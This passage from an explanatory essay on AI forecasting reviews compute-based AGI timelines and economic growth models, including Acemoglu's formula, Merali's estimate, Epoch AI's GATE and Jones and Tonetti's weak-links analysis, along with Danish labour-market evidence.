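Judging the dates is harder, because AGI hasn't arrived. Alexander calls Cotra's 2050 implausible mainly because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by a group that forecasts AI progress, also uses current expectations as the comparison and credits the brain-based method with a surprisingly good record. In about 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, and Moravec had by then settled on 2040. These forecasts agree well with current expectations, which could also be wrong.

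Only the lifetime anchor has been tested so far. If better methods have cut its requirement of 10^28 FLOP by a factor of 240, Grok 4's training run was about ten times as large as the anchor requires. Yet no model has had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. Either the anchor is too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it a weight of 5%, or methods have improved less than Epoch AI's figures suggest.

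Alexander argues that METR's results also rule out the short-horizon anchor, since agents can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. His argument seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's H is the delay before training feedback arrives, while METR measures how long a finished task takes a person. A model could learn from quick feedback and still complete long tasks. Training runs also still fall some way short of the median compute estimate for her short-horizon anchor.

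Cotra made more specific predictions about work, and several have held up. She expected models trained on quick feedback to automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service, research assistance and routine programming. In July 2020, when such models could do little more than complete a line of code, she suggested rewarding them when their programs ran without errors and passed tests. Developers have since used reinforcement learning in much the same way, and agents have improved fastest at programming. She also listed factory work such as tying knots, gluing and folding. Robots can now fold towels for paying customers, but most such work remains difficult for them.

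Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers slowly flood. Arithmetic and memorisation lay in the lowlands, and chess and theorem proving in the foothills. The peaks were movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected computers to reach by about 2048. He was right that computers would master chess and theorem proving before hand-eye coordination. But he put conversation among the peaks too, and language models could talk fluently about nearly any subject well before robots could reliably make a sandwich. Ranking tasks by the brain's computing power doesn't account for how much training data is available for each one.

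### Why forecasters turned to task length and revenue

The brain became a less useful guide once AI systems could do enough to be measured directly. In 2020, forecasters had little other evidence of how far away human-level AI was. The AI Futures forecasters now think performance trends are better evidence. They still model the growth of computing power, but they estimate the compute that AGI requires by extending the trend in METR's time horizons rather than from the brain's computing power.

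This replaces one uncertain threshold with another, because forecasters still have to decide how long a task an AI must finish before it can replace a company's programmers. The forecast dates have also changed. The group's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its April version did, mostly because of changes in the modelling. Three months later, one of the forecasters moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

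The forecasters also give some weight to revenue, which is more closely related to useful work than any test score. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts with revenue of about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The forecasters don't take this projection literally, because every earlier technology industry that grew so fast eventually levelled off, and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI.

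## Forecasts that turn computing power into economic growth

AI companies' revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much it increases an economy's output. To estimate that increase, economists combine the gains on individual tasks, and their results differ enormously. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists an OECD estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, a European Central Bank estimate of 0.29 points, and an Epoch AI estimate of 30 points.

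### Acemoglu's formula

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It rests on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output by the size of the gain multiplied by the activity's share of all costs. If accounting makes up 2% of costs and becomes 10% cheaper, for example, output rises by about 0.2%. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to AI by multiplying four numbers:

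gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of cost.

An earlier study by other researchers put the exposed share at 19.9%. For the share worth automating, Acemoglu used the 23% that Svanberg and colleagues had estimated for computer vision. The saving of 27% came from early experiments with call-centre workers and writers, and labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks was 0.57. The product is

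0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%.

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the first draft's figure as a gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The draft lowered the ten-year figure to less than 0.55% because the early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and later gains will have to come partly from harder ones.

### Merali's 20%

Merali put the results of his experiment with consultants, analysts and managers into the same formula. He kept the exposed share and the labour share, dropped the allowance for tasks not worth automating, and replaced the 27% with a much larger number. People with AI had earned 81.3% more per minute in base pay, so he treated them as 1.813 times as productive as people without it. He then assumed that better models would keep cutting task times by 8% a year, and took the fifth year as typical of the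 decade:

1.813 / 0.92⁵ ≈ 2.751.

By then a worker with AI would produce 175.1% more per minute than one without. The total is

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%.

Spread over ten years, this would add about 1.8% a year, nearly doubling growth in an economy like the United States, where income per person grows by about 2% a year.

The calculation has a mistake in the middle. The 1.751 is a rise in output per minute, but the formula calls for a cost saving, and nobody can save more than 100% of a cost. A worker who produces 2.751 times as much per minute needs 36% of the time for the same work, which saves 64%. With that figure the formula gives

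0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 ≈ 7%.

Merali could point out that Acemoglu's own summary treats cost savings and productivity improvements as equivalent. They are nearly equal for small changes, since someone who works 5% faster saves 4.8% of the time. But someone who works 175% faster saves about 64% of the time, so the productivity improvement is almost three times the saving.

Hulten's theorem is itself only accurate for small changes, so 7% isn't exact either. The right answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far buyers and firms shift towards whatever gets cheaper. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of AI-assisted work raises its use relative to other work by 2%. With an elasticity of 0, people use everything in fixed proportions. A standard production formula with Merali's inputs, assuming that workers can move to other tasks, gives these gains:

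| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 19.9% |

Merali's total would be right if the elasticity were 2. Economists who model automation usually put it below 1, which suggests a total between 8% and 12%.

Using the fifth year, by contrast, makes the forecast too low. A forecast of how much richer the country will be after ten years should use the tenth year, when workers would be 4.2 times as productive as they are without AI if Merali's trend held. His version of the formula would then give 36%. Counted as time saved, the gain rises only from 7.2% to 8.6%, because it is nearing its limit of 11.3%, the share of all costs that goes to exposed labour (0.199 × 0.57).

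The 81% is also doubtful because a cost formula should use total task time, which fell by only about 6% in the experiment. If task time starts 6% lower and then falls by 8% a year for five years, the total saving is 38%, for a gain of about 4%. This estimate may be somewhat too low because it leaves out the better grades that people with AI received.

### Which tasks the formula counts

Merali dropped the 23% because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. But checking the answers and fitting a model into a firm's systems can cost far more than running it. Keeping the 23% would cut the 7% to less than 2%. That seems too strict, because the 23% reflects the cost of building a separate image system for each task, which buyers of a general language model avoid. The correct allowance for language models is probably well above 23% and below 100%, but nobody has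 measured it.

The exposed share matters at least as much, because doubling it would double every total above. Acemoglu and Merali both hold it at 19.9% for ten years, so in their calculations AI gets better at the same tasks but takes on no new ones. When GPT-4 screened tasks for the survey of workplace tasks, it classed 63% as exposed, though that is a share of tasks instead of pay and includes any task where AI might save a tenth of the time.

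*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu leaves out AI's effect on research, which it considers the most important channel. It argues that even a mild change, such as more fields making discoveries with computing-heavy methods, could double productivity growth. Merali also leaves research out, so he thinks his 19.9% may be a lower bound. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept closer to Acemoglu's method but questioned some of his inputs. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure and about the same as Merali's corrected figure.

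These forecasts include compute only indirectly. Merali's figure of 8% a year assumes that developers keep building larger and better models, but the formula doesn't account for who pays for them.

### How GATE makes growth pay for compute

Epoch AI's *GATE* simulates a world economy in which investment buys chips and research, the resulting compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment.

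The link between compute and work is a simple rule. Below some threshold of effective compute, AI does only the small share of tasks it does today. Above it, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share, until AI can do everything:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀) / (log₁₀ T − log₁₀ C₀).

Here f is the share of tasks AI can do, f₀ is the share at the start, C is effective compute, C₀ is the threshold and T is the amount needed for full automation. Suppose f₀ is 10%, C₀ is 10^30 FLOP and T is 10^36 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds 15 percentage points, so AI can do 40% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP, 70% at 10^34 and all of them at 10^36. Davidson had tried to estimate the gap between C₀ and T.

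Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how much of each task it does. *GATE* divides the inference compute assigned to a task by the amount needed to match one person to get the number of "digital workers". If matching a bookkeeper took 10^15 FLOP per second, a data centre running at 10^20 would supply 100,000 digital bookkeepers.

As long as some tasks need people, each new machine in this model adds less output than the last, because an economy can double its machines but not its workers. Full automation removes this limit. Machines can then do all the work, so doubling the equipment roughly doubles output. For example, suppose that equipment worth $100 produces $50 of goods a year. If the owners replace whatever wore out and put another $30 of that output into new equipment, the economy grows by 30% a year. Land and natural resources can still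 slow growth, and *GATE* lets its users decide how much.

Building quickly also costs more. In *GATE*, the total extra cost rises with the square of the amount added in a year, so the extra cost per unit of equipment rises in proportion to that amount. If adding 10% to the capital stock in a year costs 5% more than the equipment itself, doubling the stock in a year costs 50% more.

### The $25 trillion that nobody invested

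In *GATE*'s default scenario, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast by economists. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year.

The investment behind that figure is just as unrealistic. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, half of what all the world's workers earn in a year. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was for $500 billion, or 2% of the $25 trillion.

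The 23% is so high because *GATE* models a single planner instead of companies. The planner knows how AI will develop and invests whatever gives people the most consumption over time. Real investors don't know whether full automation is possible, and they can't capture all the benefits of the research they pay for. *GATE* has optional settings for both problems, and both reduce investment. The 23% is best read as what the model's economy could achieve under perfect management. Since nobody invested on that scale, weak growth in 2027 won't by itself refute the rest of the model.

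The rule for automation is a more serious weakness. *GATE* ranks all tasks on one scale of difficulty, so enough compute eventually automates cooking and nursing in the same way as bookkeeping. It leaves out data, and its documentation says this could make the forecasts too optimistic, especially for work that requires physical experience. Robots' slow progress with household work suggests the concern is justified. The researchers also chose the starting share f₀ to make the model's spending on compute match actual spending, not by counting automated tasks.

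Other simplifications make the forecast too low. *GATE* holds all technology outside AI constant, so it leaves out the extra growth that could come from digital workers inventing things like better batteries or new drugs.

### When part of the work stays human

If AI does half of a worker's job for free, she can at most double her output. The same limit applies to a whole economy, which reaches it only if people move to the work that AI can't do. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, output can grow to at most ten times its original level, and if they have to do a hundredth, to at most a hundred times.

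Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, call the remaining human tasks weak links. In their model the elasticity of substitution is below 1, so every task is essential to some degree. They ask what happens if AI does some tasks without limit and at no cost, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

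where s is the share of costs that went to the automated tasks and σ is the elasticity.

| Tasks that become free | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all labour, a third of costs | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of costs | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

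Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. In their example, AI takes over all the thinking work that someone could do at a computer, which they assume is half of all labour. They report a gain of 18%, though their formula gives 19%.

That gain is very small for unlimited free thinking, partly because the calculation keeps the same number of people on the remaining tasks, so the workers whose jobs AI took over produce nothing new. If they all moved into the remaining human work and doubled its output, with no extra machines, the gain would be about 48%. Few accountants could become electricians overnight, but over a decade or two many people would change jobs or start their careers in different ones. *GATE* normally assumes that workers move freely, and this alone makes its forecasts considerably higher than they would be if workers stayed on the same tasks.

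### Growth over the next fifty years

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI helping to produce the ideas that improve machines. Their forecast depends on how much faster machines improve than people, which they estimate from history. In US private business since 1950, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each did. In the computer industry, the difference was 9.5 points.

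If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people would be only 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model no longer applies. Income becomes infinite only if machines eventually take over every essential task, or all but a vanishing share. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

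Jones and Tonetti's estimate of past automation is the weakest part of their paper. There are no statistics on which tasks moved from people to machines, so they used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. When they halved the pace of automation as a check, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary.

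If the tool's answers are even roughly right, automation doesn't automatically speed up growth. Machines took over almost half of all tasks in 73 years, and growth stayed about the same. Automation did keep growth going, though. Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of the period's productivity growth in private business would have disappeared if no further tasks had moved to machines after 1950.

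### If nearly everything can be automated

People who expect explosive growth mostly accept that bottlenecks exist, and *GATE* also requires an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. They disagree with skeptics about how long the bottlenecks will last.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a talk by Jones and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario reached 13% in the version the post discusses. The post attributes the difference mainly to earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the wider dispute to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth.

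A bottleneck limits how much richer an economy can get, but not how quickly it gets there, so the speed of automation matters. With an elasticity of 0.3, making 95% of work free would raise output 3.6-fold even if no displaced worker found anything else to do. Spread over a century, that would add 1.3% a year. Over ten years, it would add almost 14% a year, and more if people moved into the remaining jobs, though growth would slow afterwards. The formula for weak links gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't include how long automation takes.

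In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the large gains will be delayed because growth will accelerate only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Rewiring is a bottleneck in the strict sense, since a factory can't run without it. A kindergarten class frees parents to work but is otherwise mostly not an input to anything else, so it holds back growth in a different way. As other things get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on such services, and an economy that spends mostly on slowly improving services grows slowly.

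Scarcity also raises the reward for automating the remaining tasks. If electricians become the main constraint on building factories, their pay rises and a robot that can wire a building becomes very valuable. Jones and Tonetti include this incentive in their model, where firms switch to machines when workers cost more. But a large reward doesn't guarantee that someone will invent the machine. For example, employers would already pay well for a robot that could clean hotel rooms, but they still don't have one.

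Since building *GATE*, Epoch AI has come to think that explosive growth could happen in a wider range of scenarios than it had supposed. Its evidence comes mostly from running the model, and so depends on the model's assumption that enough compute can automate everything.

### Revenue, use and pay so far

The AI Futures forecasters start from a growth rate at which AI revenue doubles about every six months, while the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 7 points over six months. Buyers have evidently paid more as models improved, but revenue also grows when more people hear about a product or a company raises its prices.

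The level of revenue is easier to interpret than its growth. The forecasters' starting figure of $20 billion a year equals one dollar for every $2,500 that the world's workers earn. AI's work could be worth many times its price, as when a firm pays $2 for an answer that saves it $26. But even at ten times the price, the benefit would equal less than half a percent of world pay. Acemoglu predicted an effect of roughly that size, though he was forecasting for one country and revenue won't stay at $20 billion.

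The most direct early evidence on workers comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots were already widespread, and many employers encouraged their use. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but their earnings and hours did not change detectably. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects.

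By Acemoglu's numbers, a 27% saving on every exposed task would free about 5% of working time across the economy. The Danish workers saved a smaller share of their time, even though their occupations were chosen for being highly exposed. They probably used AI for only some of the tasks it could help with, and exposure figures don't measure actual use. AI may still have produced gains while pay stayed flat, since an employer can keep the gain or a worker can take it as an easier day. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could finish tasks of several hours, so they provide little evidence about the effect of later models.

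It will take longer to tell from national statistics which forecasts are right. Productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next, so nobody could detect Acemoglu's increase of 0.07 points, and an increase of 0.7 points would take years to establish. But a much larger acceleration would be visible almost at once. In Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario, growth starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the rate they use for the present economy.
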